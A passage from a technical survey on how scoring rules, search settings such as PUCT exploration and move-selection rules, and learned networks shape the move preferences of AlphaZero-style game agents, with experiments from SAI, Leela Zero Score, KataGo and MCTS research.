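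In their 7×7 experiment, Morandin and colleagues took five positions, each with at least two winning moves, and had 13 networks choose a move with $\mu = 0$ and $\lambda$ at 0, 0.5 and 1. In three positions, raising $\lambda$ made the networks choose the move with the largest margin more often. In the other two, they already chose it more than 90% of the time at $\lambda = 0$. In one of those two, every legal move won, including a pass. Indifference among wins therefore need not lead to careless play, because the policy prior may still favour the best move. Some training runs in the study had used $\lambda = 0.5$ in self-play, which may have taught the policy to favour larger wins.

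*SAI* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2019) reports a later, larger test on a 9×9 board. Three strong networks played with different scoring settings and a fixed 1,000 visits per move, with 400 games for each combination. The table shows their average results as White, both against a much weaker network and against themselves with ordinary scoring.

| Scoring | Wins against weak network | Average winning margin | Wins against itself | Average winning margin |
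|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ($\lambda = \mu = 0$) | 97.2% | 7.5 | 69.2% | 8.9 |
| $\lambda = 1$, $\mu = 0$ | 96.5% | 16.6 | 57.3% | 13.6 |
| $\lambda = \mu = 1$ | 80.8% | 31.2 | 43.8% | 15.5 |
| $\lambda = 1$, $\mu = 0.5$, only when ahead | 90.7% | 36.2 | 52.5% | 22.2 |

The networks stayed the same, so the new scoring caused the larger margins. The averages cover only games that the strong network won, so turning narrow wins into losses also raises the average. This effect can explain little of the increase in the second row against the weak network, where the margin more than doubled while the win rate fell by less than a percentage point. Against an equal opponent, the new scoring led to many more losses. With $\lambda = \mu = 1$, the networks' win rate as Black against themselves fell from 30% to 0.5%.

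Morandin and colleagues also ran a blind comparison with Leela Zero. Two strong amateurs judged 20 wins by each program against the same weak network without knowing which program had played. Leela Zero had won by an average of 6.3 points and SAI, with $\lambda = 1$ and $\mu = 0$, by 16.0. The judges found no inferior moves by the winner in 18 of SAI's games and 11 of Leela Zero's. This confirms that people can see the difference, but it is weaker evidence about the source of that difference because the programs had different networks. Leela Zero had won all 200 of the games from which its sample came, and SAI had won 194 of 200.

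SAI's developers changed the scoring through the rules of the game in a match against Oh Chimin, a Korean amateur of professional strength. SAI played with ordinary scoring and won the first game by 2.5 points, with moves its developers thought inferior. They then made it give up extra points, and it won with handicaps of 2 and 4 points, lost with 6, and won with 6 after switching colours. SAI's network does not take komi as an input, so a handicap only changes which point on the curve the program uses. Its wins with these handicaps suggest that it had been wasting points it could have kept, although five games against one opponent are weak evidence.

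The same indifference arises among losses. When a program is far behind, every move has a chance of winning close to zero, so ordinary scoring barely favours moves that keep the game close. In games where the weak network started with two extra stones and White had a komi of 6.5, two of the strong networks won less than 5% of the time with ordinary scoring. With $\lambda = 0.5$, which overstates the chances of a player who is behind, they won 12.0% and 22.5%. The third network showed no clear change, and $\lambda = 1$ gave no further improvement for any of them. An agent can therefore win more often by maximising something other than its estimated chance of winning, if the search cannot distinguish between the estimates for different moves.

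### Leela Zero Score and the cost of retraining

A possibly simpler option is to drop winning from the score and maximise the expected margin. Go programmers had long said that this does not work, but Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) found no published evidence either way. In *Leela Zero Score*, they trained a version of Leela Zero on a 9×9 board to predict the final margin instead of the winner.

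The paper's best network played 15 games against Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and one of the authors, and lost 14. Its only win came in one of the five games with 20,000 visits per move, while the other ten used 400. The program attacked directly and did not seem to sacrifice a few stones for a better result later. In balanced positions, it repeatedly tried to increase its margin when it could have won narrowly, and lost.

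One would expect this kind of play from the objective. Suppose the program can take a certain win by half a point, or attack with a 30% chance of winning by 40 points and a 70% chance of losing by 5. The attack has an expected margin of 8.5 points, so an agent that maximises expected margin should attack. KataGo's utility with $c = 0.4$ and $x_0 = 0$ is about 1.0 for the certain win and −0.4 for the attack.

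But a program that misjudges its attacks would play the same way. If its estimates were right, the gambles would gain points on average, but Pasqualini and colleagues describe the attacks as self-deluding. They say only that the behaviour may be a direct effect of training on the margin.

Leela Zero Score's general weakness makes its style hard to interpret. Pasqualini and colleagues compared it with networks from SAI's training run using Elo ratings, a scale on which a 400-point advantage means 10-to-1 odds of winning. It won 92.5% of its games against a SAI network rated about 2,500, 48% against one rated about 3,000, and 15.5% against one rated about 3,500. After a similar number of training games, it was rated about 1,500 points below SAI, which implies that its best network would beat SAI's best less than once in 5,000 games. Training also stalled early, and enlarging the network after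 about 900,000 self-play games brought no meaningful improvement over the next 400,000.

Retraining had changed much more than the objective. Leela Zero Score's network learned from its own games, and both its value output and its policy differed from those of a program trained to win. The developers also turned off resignation and changed the rules for passing, since a program trained to maximize its score should keep playing while it can still gain points. Although they trained for margin, they still promoted a new network only if it won at least 55% of 400 games against the old one. The experiment is good evidence that this training process produces a weaker player, but it does not show how much of the aggression comes from the score objective and how much from misjudging positions.

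### Rescoring or retraining?

An experimenter can change an agent's scoring by keeping the network and recomputing its values under a new rule, as in SAI, or by training a new network from scratch, as in Leela Zero Score. Recomputing works only if the network's outputs distinguish between results that the new rule treats differently. SAI's two output numbers give the chance of winning at every komi. KataGo's network estimates the chance of winning separately from the mean and spread of the margin, and the search combines them, so Wu could change $c$ partway through a training run without restarting it.

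AlphaZero's single value cannot be used to work out the expected margin or the chance of a draw. Conversely, Leela Zero Score's expected margin cannot be used to work out the chance of winning, because a margin of +0.5 may mean a certain narrow win or a gamble between a large win and a large loss.

Rescoring takes little compute and leaves the weights unchanged, which makes it a cleaner swap experiment than retraining. However, the old rule still influences the agent. The network's estimates describe how games ended when both players used the old scoring, and its policy still favours moves that did well under it. Rescoring therefore measures how the existing agent responds to a new rule, which may differ from how an agent trained under that rule would play.

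Retraining lets every part adapt, but it also introduces differences unrelated to the scoring. SAI's two 9×9 training runs ended with different preferred opening moves, although both trained on wins and losses and arrived at 7 points as fair komi. The runs also differed in network size and search budget. An experimenter who had changed the scoring between them might easily have attributed the different openings to that change. Several runs under each scoring rule would show how much preferences vary when the scoring stays the same.

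### What a draw is worth

Draws are the simplest case for rescoring. If a network estimates separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, the value of a position is

$$V_d = p_{\text{win}} + d\, p_{\text{draw}} - p_{\text{loss}}$$

where $d$ is the score for a draw. As the safe and sharp moves in the dice game showed, a small change in $d$ can reverse a choice, so an agent's caution may depend on a number that its designers set to zero without much thought.

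The draw value $d$ matters most where draws are common. In three 100-game finals of the Top Chess Engine Championship, the chess engines Leela and Stockfish drew 81 games in Season 14, 79 in Season 15 and 71 in Season 17, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero* page. With 81 draws, lowering $d$ from 0 to −0.2 reduces a player's average score per game by 0.16, about eight times as much as turning one win into a loss.

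When the search switches between players, AlphaZero-type programs get the opponent's score by reversing the sign of the agent's. If a draw is worth −0.2 to the agent, the search scores it as +0.2 for the opponent and models the opponent as aiming for draws. This model is wrong if the opponent also dislikes draws. Scoring a draw at −0.2 for both players would fix this, but their scores would no longer add up to zero, so the program could not get one by reversing the sign of the other.

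Some chess engines, including Leela Chess Zero, have a setting called "contempt" that makes them avoid draws against opponents assumed to be weaker. Contempt can work by lowering the score of a draw or by raising the estimated chance of beating a weaker player. Both methods make the engine choose sharper moves, but only the first changes how it scores outcomes, since the second changes its prediction of how the opponent will play. Someone who sees fewer quiet moves after turning contempt on therefore needs to know which method the engine uses before attributing the change to the scoring.

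### Paying for speed

An agent will prefer a fast win to a slow one only if its score depends on time. A draw score does not create this preference, and neither does a potential-based bonus for material, which leaves the best moves unchanged.

Discounting is the standard way to make an agent prefer faster wins. With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, a win after $n$ more moves is worth $\gamma^n$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a win in 10 moves is worth 0.90 and a win in 30 is worth 0.74. The agent would therefore give up a certain win in 30 moves for a line that ends in 10, even if that line lost almost 9% of the time. At $\gamma = 0.999$ it would accept a risk of only about 1%, but a win in 10 moves would then be worth just 0.002 more than a win in 12, and a network whose values are wrong by 0.01 could reverse that order. The discount has to be strong enough that the network's errors don't hide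 it and weak enough that the agent doesn't take large risks to win sooner. In some games, no value of $\gamma$ may do both.

Discounting also affects losses. A loss in 30 moves scores −0.74 and one in 10 scores −0.90, so a losing agent prolongs the game. This behavior follows directly from the scoring, though an observer might mistake it for stubbornness learned by the network.

A limit on game length also favors faster wins, but only when the game might reach the limit. AlphaZero's rule counted overlong games as draws. Under a rule like this, if a win scores 1 and a draw 0, a slow plan that has a 5% chance of reaching the limit and is otherwise certain to win is worth 0.95. The network can learn how the limit changes a position's value only if its input includes the move number. Otherwise, the same board sometimes leads to a win and sometimes to a draw by the limit, and the network's estimate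 settles somewhere between the two.

Developers can also add a tie-breaker that applies only when the result is hardly in doubt, such as MoHex's rule for finishing won games. Wu gave KataGo a tiny bias towards passing when passing and playing on would lead to the same score, which slightly shortens the end of the game. Leela Chess Zero has a more general tool, an extra network output that estimates how many moves are left. A search can use such an estimate to favour shorter games when winning and longer ones when losing, without discounting every result.

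A moves-left output is another possible source of slow wins. If the search doesn't use the estimate, the agent has no preference for faster wins, and the scoring is responsible. If the search uses it and the agent still wins slowly, the estimate may be wrong, which is a fault in the network, or the bonus for faster wins may be too small to affect the search. Varying the size of the bonus while keeping the network fixed would help distinguish these cases.

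### A survival reward on a power grid

Outside games, lasting longer may be the whole objective. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, trained AlphaZero-style agents to keep a simulated grid with 14 substations running for up to 8,064 time steps by rerouting power. Rewarding every step fits that goal, whereas a Hex agent that earned a point for every move would have a reason to prolong a won game. They compared several reward rules, each with four training runs, and averaged the best survival time from each run.

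| Reward at each step | Average best survival (steps) |
|---|---|
| 1 while the grid runs, 0 if it fails or the action is illegal | 7,937 |
| Higher when lines are less loaded and fewer are disconnected | 7,486 |
| Power consumed divided by power generated, minus 0.9 | 6,705 |
| Weighted sum of four goals, including cost and spare capacity | 4,484 |

Zetto and colleagues conclude that a simple survival reward guides the search better than complex ones, which may distract the agent with conflicting subgoals. But the agents were not all trained for the same number of steps. The agent with the power-loss reward in the third row trained too slowly to reach 40 million steps in the available time, so its result of 6,705 may partly reflect a shorter run. The paper does not make clear whether this also applies to the four-goal reward. The comparison between the top two rows is safer and shows a gain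 of about 6%. The paper also reports 7,403 steps for Rainbow PPO, a method without tree search, but that agent trained for about 100,000 steps, compared with about 40 million for the AlphaZero-style agents.

The table is also hard to treat as a comparison of objectives because, whatever the reward, the agent finally picks the action whose branch of the search tree survives longest. The reward influences which branches the search explores, but the rule for choosing among them favours survival, as does the test. Zetto and colleagues mention this match as one reason the survival reward works well. An agent with the power-loss reward searches for efficiency and then chooses for survival, so its result does not show what an agent that pursued efficiency throughout would do.

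The rewards also differ greatly in size. The power-loss reward cannot exceed 0.1, while one of the weights in the four-goal reward is 200. Unless the exploration settings compensate for this, the search will explore differently with each reward. The experiment therefore supports using a survival reward to guide this search towards survival, but it is much weaker evidence that simple objectives are better than complex ones in general.

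## Which preferences come from the search?

Two agents with the same network and the same scoring can have different preferences if they search differently. The search determines which future positions the network evaluates, how those evaluations combine into a value for each move, and which statistic is used to choose the move. Each of these can favour one kind of move over another, even if nobody intended it.

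### How long the prior outweighs the values

In one version of the dice game, the network correctly valued the sharp move H at 0.42 and the safe move S at 0.40. The agent still played S, because it had only 50 simulations and the priors were 0.8 for S and 0.2 for H. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, explain what visit counts measure in a case like this. They show that the PUCT rule keeps each move's share of the visits close to the policy $y$ that maximises

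$$\sum_a y(a)\,Q(a) - \lambda_N\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, y), \qquad \lambda_N \approx \frac{c_{\text{puct}}}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of simulations. The first term is the average value of the moves the policy chooses. The second penalizes the policy for differing from the prior $P$, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two are equal and grows as they move apart. Quadrupling the number of simulations halves the weight of the penalty, so the prior's influence fades but never reaches zero.

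The match is close because each simulation goes to the move where one more visit would raise this expression fastest. If the values stayed fixed, the visit shares for two moves would be within 2 percentage points of the exact solution after 50 simulations.

Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, describe the solution more simply: it is essentially the policy that makes the sum $Q + U$ equal for every move. PUCT always visits the move with the highest sum, and the visit shrinks that move's bonus, so the sums draw together. Let $x$ be S's share of the visits. Leaving out the 1 in the denominator of $U$, the two sums are equal when

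$$Q_S + \frac{c_{\text{puct}} P_S}{\sqrt{N}\,x} = Q_H + \frac{c_{\text{puct}} P_H}{\sqrt{N}\,(1-x)}$$

S has the most visits as long as $x$ is above one half. Setting $x = 1/2$ and solving for $N$ gives the budget at which the lead changes hands:

$$N^* = \left(\frac{2\,c_{\text{puct}}\,(P_S - P_H)}{Q_H - Q_S}\right)^2$$

With $c_{\text{puct}} = 1.5$, this is $(1.8/0.02)^2$, or 8,100 simulations.

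| Simulations | Visits to S | Visits to H | Most-visited move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39 | 11 | S |
| 800 | 580 | 220 | S |
| 8,100 | 4,050 | 4,050 | tie |
| 10,000 | 4,700 | 5,300 | H |

With 800 simulations per move, the number AlphaZero used in training, the agent would still choose the worse move. It would need about ten times as many to choose the better one.

Under this formula, the bias also mostly affects close decisions. If H were better by 0.2 instead of 0.02, S would lose its lead after 81 simulations. Multiplying every score by ten has the same effect. With the original gap of 0.02, halving the exploration constant lowers the crossover to 2,025 simulations, while the growing constant in *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* would keep S ahead until about 52,000.

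Whether the agent is making a mistake depends on which of the network's outputs is more accurate. In the dice game, the values are correct by construction. In a real network, a difference of 0.02 may be smaller than the error in either value, and the prior may be more accurate.

To test for this bias, an experimenter can run the same network on the same positions at several budgets, with $c_{\text{puct}}$ held constant. A preference that comes from visit counts should weaken as the budget grows. The experimenter can also use the formula with the logged priors and values to predict the budget at which each position's choice should switch, though only approximately, because values change during a search. If the choices switch at budgets quite different from those predicted, or don't switch at all, something else is contributing to the preference.

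### Rules for the final move

The agent could avoid the prior's influence by playing the move with the highest $Q$, which is H at every budget in the table. But this rule gives the same weight to a value based on one simulation as to one based on thousands. If a third move had been visited only once and that visit returned 0.60, the agent would play it.

A lower confidence bound is a compromise between the two rules. It subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each value and picks the move with the highest result:

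$$\mathrm{LCB}(a) = Q(a) - z\,\frac{\sigma_a}{\sqrt{N(a)}}$$

Here $\sigma_a$ is the standard deviation of the evaluations below the move, and $z$ sets how cautious the rule is. Suppose $z$ is 2 and $\sigma_a$ is 0.2 for both moves. After 50 simulations the bounds are 0.34 for S and 0.30 for H, so the agent plays S. After 800 they are 0.383 and 0.393, so it plays H.

Grill and colleagues propose a fourth rule, which computes the exact solution $\bar{\pi}$ of their optimisation problem and draws the move from it. Frankston and Howard call this the optimised posterior policy. The table shows the move each rule favours.

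| Rule | 50 simulations | 800 simulations | 10,000 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most visits | S | S | H |
| Highest $Q$ | H | H | H |
| Highest lower confidence bound | S | H | H |
| Optimised posterior policy (likeliest move) | S | S | H |

The optimised policy agrees with the visit counts throughout because it contains the same penalty for leaving the prior. But it can represent finer distinctions among 18 moves than the visit counts from five simulations can, because those counts are whole numbers. It also adjusts sooner. If the search discovers late that a move is good, that move may need many more visits to overtake a rival, whereas the optimised policy changes as soon as $Q$ does. Some delay remains because $Q$ is an average and changes slowly after many visits.

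The lower confidence bound can create a preference for safety. If the evaluations below H had a standard deviation of 0.6 instead of 0.2, H's bound after 800 simulations would be 0.34 and the agent would play S. The rule penalises moves whose evaluations vary, which isn't quite the same as penalising risk, because a value network can return a steady 0.42 for a move that usually either wins or loses.

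The move-selection rule is the easiest part of the agent to swap. It acts after the search has finished, so an experimenter can save the visits, values and priors at the root once and apply every rule to them. If the preference changes, the rule caused the difference, because the network and the rest of the search stayed the same. The test works for separate positions but not for whole games, because a different move leads to a different next position.

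Grill and colleagues ran a related experiment with a scaled-down version of MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that searches in a learned model of its environment. They used the optimised policy to choose actions, to select moves inside the search, or as the training target for the prior, and then for all three. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, with 5 simulations per decision, most of the improvement came from the training target. With 50 simulations, most of it came from selection inside the search, and choosing actions with the optimised policy made no noticeable difference. This fits the theory, because visit shares approach the exact solution as the budget grows. However, they trained new networks for each variant and measured game scores, so the experiment doesn't show how the rule changes the preferences of a fixed agent.

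Frankston and Howard go further and rebuild the search around the optimised policy. Their program, RMCTS, distributes simulations according to the prior alone, then works back from the leaves, computing an optimised policy at every position. This lets it evaluate positions in large batches. In Othello, a search of 1,024 simulations from one position took 8.9 milliseconds instead of 390. But because the values no longer influence which positions the search visits, a move with a tiny prior may get no simulations, however good it is. Replacing ordinary MCTS with RMCTS would therefore change both the exploration and the final choice, which makes it a poor test of either.

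### Exploration settings that favour a kind of move

PUCT's bonus ignores how much a move's evaluations vary. Weichart (2025), in *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, derives rules that take this variation into account. One of them, PUCT-V, sends each simulation to the move with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c_1 P(a)\,\sigma_a\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)} + c_2 P(a)\,\frac{\log N}{1+N(a)}$$

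Weichart reports that the new rules match or outperform their counterparts without variance terms on several benchmarks, with no extra computation. The rules change how the search distributes simulations but leave the method for picking the final move unchanged. When that method selects by visit count, the distribution of simulations determines the move.

Suppose two moves have equal values and equal priors, but their evaluations have a standard deviation of 0.6 for the first move and 0.2 for the second. Ordinary PUCT would give each about 400 of 800 simulations. PUCT-V, with $c_1 = \sqrt{2}$ and $c_2 = 3$, would give the first about 490 and the second about 310. An agent that plays the most-visited move would seem to prefer volatile positions, although its scoring and network value both moves equally. Playing the move with the highest $Q$ instead would remove this preference.

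Another exploration setting, $\alpha$, controls the shape of the random noise that AlphaZero adds at the root during self-play. Small values concentrate the noise on a few moves, and large values spread it almost evenly. DeepMind used 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go, which have roughly 35, 80 and 250 legal moves per position. Weiner, Montañez and colleagues point out in *Hyperparameter Choice as Search Bias in AlphaZero* that $\alpha$ was the only search parameter the developers varied between the three games, so the choice brought some human knowledge into a program that learned without human games.

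Weiner and colleagues tested ten values of $\alpha$ in Connect 4, using ten networks for each value and 40 simulations per search, in a round-robin tournament. The best setting won about 45% of its games, against 32% for nearly uniform noise, but they say they need more tests to establish statistical significance. Win rates also measure playing strength rather than preference. AlphaZero doesn't use the noise in matches, so $\alpha$ can affect match play only through what the network learned from noisy games, and switching the noise off after training won't undo that learning.

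### One refutation among ten replies

A move is bad if the opponent has one good reply to it, however many poor replies there are. Minimax applies this rule directly, whereas MCTS averages over simulations and approaches the same result only as they concentrate on the best reply.

In an invented position, the agent has two moves. The quiet move is worth 0.2. The greedy move wins a pawn and allows ten replies. Nine of them leave the agent at 0.6, and the tenth refutes the move and leaves the agent at −1. Minimax values the greedy move at −1. Averaging the replies equally gives (9 × 0.6 − 1)/10 = 0.44, which ranks the greedy move above the quiet one.

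How soon the search corrects this depends on its settings. Suppose the prior gives the refutation 1% and the other replies 11% each, and $c_{\text{puct}}$ is 1.5. If unvisited moves start at $Q = 0$, as in AlphaGo Zero, the refutation gets its first visit by the tenth simulation through the greedy move, because the other replies look poor for the opponent. Two more simulations bring the greedy move's average down to 0.2. If unvisited moves start at −1, the refutation has to wait for about 900 simulations. By then the greedy move has an average of 0.6 over 900 visits, and it takes another 300 simulations through the refutation to bring that down to 0.2:

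$$\frac{900 \times 0.6 - 300}{1200} = 0.2$$

Even then the greedy move has 1,200 visits, and an agent that picks the most-visited move will play it until the quiet move has more. A setting that many users never check has changed the delay by a factor of a hundred. Over many positions, the agent would appear to be biased toward material.

Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, studied such positions in chess. They call a position a trap if the player's last move lets the opponent force a quick win, and the trap's level is the depth of that win. In 200 grandmaster games, the player could move into a shallow trap in about 12% of the positions after 47 plies (single moves by either side).

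They tested UCT, an older form of MCTS that has no prior and evaluates leaves by playing random moves to the end of the game. The table gives UCT's values for one chess board at each level. A correct value for the trap move would be close to −1.

| Trap level | UCT's best move | Trap move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | 0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | 0.011 | 0.004 |

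UCT rated the trap move below its top-rated move each time, but the gap was 0.01 or less at levels 5 and 7. More simulations did not reliably help. When Ramanujan and colleagues started UCT inside the trap and let it search ten times as many positions as minimax needed to find the forced win, its estimate for traps at level 5 and deeper generally stayed above −0.15. In the level-7 trap, UCT spent nearly 95% of its time on positions deeper than the win it was missing.

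Averaging makes such mistakes slow to correct. In *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012), the same three researchers calculate how many perfect results a move needs to raise its average to a target $\tau$. If it has $n$ visits and an average of $v$, the number is

$$n\,\frac{\tau - v}{1 - \tau}$$

A winning move with an average value of 0.2 after 1,000 visits needs 1,667 straight wins to reach 0.7. In artificial game trees with a shallow win for the agent in one branch and a deep refutation in the other, UCT took about 560 simulations to settle on the win when its first estimates favoured the winning branch, and 3,800 when they favoured the losing one.

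These experiments predate AlphaGo, and a trained network may recognise a trap as soon as the search reaches it. But better evaluation doesn't guarantee this. Replacing UCT's random games with the handwritten evaluation function of GNU Chess made UCT much stronger, yet with 50,000 simulations it was still only about as strong as a two-ply minimax search using the same function.

The effect of the search also depends on the game, so a bias caused by averaging in chess may not appear in another game. Ramanujan and colleagues consider shallow traps very unlikely in Go, where the result depends on territory across the whole board. *Trade-Offs in Sampling-Based Adversarial Planning* describes Mancala, a game of moving seeds between pits, as one in which both UCT and minimax play well with little modification.

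Minimax can itself create preferences. Suppose ten moves are all worth exactly 0, and the network's evaluation of each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the ten evaluations will be about 0.15 on average, compared with about 0.06 for two moves. A minimax agent would thus overrate positions in which it has many options and underrate those in which its opponent does, so it would seem to value mobility for its own sake.

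An experimenter can test whether averaging causes a preference by saving the search tree and recomputing its values by minimax, using the same leaf evaluations. If the preference disappears, averaging was at least part of the cause. If it remains, averaging may still be responsible, because it also influenced which positions the search explored, and the tree may not include the trap. A short exhaustive search from the same position can find a trap that the tree missed, provided the refutation is only a few plies deep.

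### Pushing a loss over the horizon

A search can also misjudge a move because it stops too early. The computer scientist Hans Berliner described the best-known form of this problem in the 1970s and named it the horizon effect. It occurs when a program can't prevent a loss but can delay it past the depth it searches.

Suppose a chess program looks four plies ahead and evaluates positions by counting material. Its bishop is trapped, and the opponent will capture it on the fourth ply, a loss of three points. The program could instead attack the queen with a pawn. The opponent takes the pawn, which uses up two plies, and the bishop is still on the board when the search stops. The program calculates a loss of one point instead of three, so it gives up the pawn. On its next turn it faces the same problem and gives up another. When it runs out of such moves, it loses the bishop anyway, for a total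 loss of five points instead of three.

In game records, an agent that gives up pawns to push a loss past its search horizon looks as if it prefers pawn attacks in bad positions or refuses to accept losses. An agent with discounted scores also delays its losses, but delaying does improve its score. An experimenter can distinguish the two by replacing the search with an exact solver's results and keeping each agent's scoring rule. The discounted agent will still delay, whereas the agent with the short horizon will stop giving up pawns. Without a solver, the experimenter can deepen the search, but it has to reach past every available delay. If two delaying moves remain and the search goes only two plies deeper, the program can play both and still push the loss past the horizon.

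An AlphaZero-type search has no fixed depth. It goes deep along moves that the prior and the values favour and barely explores others, so the horizon differs between branches. It evaluates leaves with a network, and if that evaluation accounts for a trapped bishop, the leaf's value already includes the bishop's coming loss and delaying it gains nothing. The horizon effect therefore occurs only when the search stops too early and the network's evaluation fails to account for what comes next, so either a longer search or a better network can remove it. A limit on game length also cuts off the future, but it is part of the scoring because it changes the actual result.

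### When more search makes decisions worse

The tests so far assume that a larger budget brings an agent closer to correct play. But in the 1980s, researchers found artificial games in which deeper minimax searches led to worse moves, an effect known as lookahead pathology. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) looked for the same effect in UCT.

In an invented family of games, every position is a win for one side. A player in a lost position has only losing moves. A player in a won position has at least one winning move, and each of the other moves loses with probability $\gamma$, called the critical rate. At $\gamma = 0$ every move from a won position wins, and at $\gamma = 1$ exactly one does.

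Real games can also leave little room for error. Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated critical rates in chess, using Stockfish searches of about 20 plies to decide who was winning. In about 40–50% of the positions they sampled, more than 90% of the alternatives to the best move changed the winner.

Their main theorem concerns games with $\gamma = 1$. It states that UCT with a budget of $N$ positions will show the pathology, even if it evaluates every position perfectly, when its exploration constant satisfies

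$$c \ge \sqrt{\frac{N^3}{2\log N}}$$

Such a large constant forces UCT to examine the tree level by level, whatever values it finds. The further down it looks, the more alike the two branches become. With two moves per position, the model gives these shares of positions that are won for the agent:

| Plies after the agent's move | After the winning move | After the losing move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
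| 3 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 5 | 68.8% | 65.6% |
| 7 | 67.2% | 66.4% |

A small search tree shows a clear difference between the moves' average values. As the tree grows, the averages include more positions that barely distinguish the moves, so they converge.

The theorem alone has little relevance to practical agents. It requires a constant of about 330 for a budget of 100 positions and about 233,000 for a budget of 10,000, while Ramanujan and colleagues used 0.4 in their chess experiments. Nguyen and Ramanujan expect that they could tighten the bound, because pathology often appeared in their experiments at much lower constants.

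Those experiments used games 50 plies deep and budgets from 10 to 100,000 simulations, with 500 games for each combination of settings. UCT chose the move with the highest average value, not the one with the most visits. Each position's value came from a random draw from Stockfish's evaluations of real won or lost positions, which imitated an imperfect evaluation function. At $\gamma = 1$, accuracy fell as the budget grew for all five exploration constants, all three branching factors and both sets of evaluations. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the effect was clearest with many moves per position and a high exploration constant, and at $\gamma = 0.5$ it almost disappeared.

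A further test replaced the noisy evaluations with true values, as an exact solver would give. The pathology then appeared only at high exploration settings. Too much exploration can therefore cause it without any evaluation error, while at ordinary settings it needs both averaging and evaluation errors. The pathology is not limited to searches that average, since minimax search with alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that can't affect the result, also showed it, particularly when $\gamma$ was 0.7 or more.

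It is unclear how much of this applies to AlphaZero-type agents. The search in the artificial games uses no policy prior, which would normally keep it away from most bad moves. The evaluation errors are also independent across positions, while a real network tends to make similar errors in similar positions. Nguyen and Ramanujan leave open whether the pathology occurs in real applications and recommend plotting performance against search budget before relying on UCT.

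Tests of preference should also use several search budgets and measure accuracy at each, to reveal whether accuracy falls as the budget grows. If it falls between 100 and 10,000 simulations, an increase in safe moves over that range doesn't show that safe moves are better or that the agent "really" prefers them.

### Does enough search correct the network?

One argument against the need for much of this diagnosis is that MCTS converges to perfect play. With enough simulations, the search reaches finished games, and the network's mistakes lose their influence. On this view, the network is only a shortcut, the agent as a whole optimizes for its scoring rule, and any preference that conflicts with that rule is temporary.

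Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári showed in 2006 that UCT finds the best move as the number of simulations approaches infinity, but practical searches run far too few to get close to that limit. With 35 legal moves per position, chess has 1,225 sequences of one move and one reply, more than AlphaZero could visit with the 800 simulations it ran per move in training. Except near the end of a game, almost every value in such a search comes from the network.

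UCT can also converge extremely slowly. Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, constructed a simple one-player problem to show this. The agent moves along a chain of steps and can leave at any point. With 20 steps, the reward is 0.95 for leaving at once, 0.90 for leaving one step later, and so on down to zero. Only an agent that reaches the end receives 1. Each step before the last lowers the reward for leaving, so UCT spends nearly all its simulations on the early exits.

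Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, correct an oversight in the original proofs and extend the result to AlphaZero's search. Let $m_d$ be the number of simulations that have passed through step $d$ when the search first finds the reward of 1. With equal priors for going on and leaving, and $c = c_{\text{puct}}/2$, they show that

$$m_{d-1} \ge \left(\frac{m_d}{cD}\right)^2$$

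The required number of simulations therefore roughly squares with each step back towards the start. For 20 steps and $c_{\text{puct}} = 4$, the paper's general formula gives at least $2^{256}$ simulations, or about $10^{77}$. (The paper's figure of $2^{2048}$ for this example follows from the formula only with natural logarithms instead of base-2 ones.) A complete binary tree of that depth has about a million endpoints, so an exhaustive search would find the reward easily.

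The example is a worst case. A prior that favoured going on would shorten the search, and Orseau and Munos note that the bound doesn't apply to a program that avoids revisiting finished positions when nothing is random. The agent could also have a very strong preference for the early exit, taking it in every such problem, and lose only 0.05 each time, since it gets 0.95 instead of 1.

More typical cases lie between this and rapid correction. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* hid winning plans in artificial binary trees and found that UCT's search time grew exponentially with the depth of the moves the plan depended on. A fitted curve implies that two extra plies before the first such move multiplied the time needed to find it by about 2.4. The delay would presumably be worse in games with more moves per position.

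Whether search corrects a network depends largely on where the network's errors are. As the dice game showed, a few simulations can outweigh a single misjudged position, but no practical number of simulations will correct an error that recurs at every depth the search can reach. A preference that remains after a hundredfold increase in simulations might therefore come from the scoring, a widespread error in the network, or the search still not having found a good move.

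## How can a preference be traced to the learned network?

Turning the search off and letting the network choose moves alone tests the network more directly than adding simulations does. The scoring still has some influence, because the network learned from scored games, but the search budget, the exploration constant and the visit counts no longer affect the choice.

### Playing without search

An agent can use a network with policy and value outputs to choose moves in two ways. It can play the move with the highest prior, which uses only the policy output. Or it can try each legal move, evaluate the resulting position once, and play the move with the best value. The second method uses only the value output, and the prior can't affect the result because every move gets exactly one evaluation.

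Running the policy output alone, the one-step lookahead and the full agent on the same positions gives three rates to compare. In explanation C of the dice game, the policy output alone plays the safe move S (prior 0.8 against 0.2), while the one-step lookahead plays the sharp move H (value 0.42 against 0.40). The preference for S therefore starts in the policy output. In explanations A and B, the priors are equal and the lookahead plays S, so the network must assign S a higher value. The test can't distinguish A from B because it doesn't show whether S is actually better.

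The rate at which an agent plays the safe move can overstate how strongly its network prefers that move. If the policy output gives the safe move a probability of 51% in each of 100 positions, an agent that always takes the most probable move will play it all 100 times. Recording the average probability as well shows whether the preference is strong or only consistent.

Grupen and colleagues measured a disagreement of this kind in three solved games: tic-tac-toe, a 4×4 version of it, and Connect Four. They turned the lookahead into a policy by giving each move a probability that rises with the value of the position it leads to:

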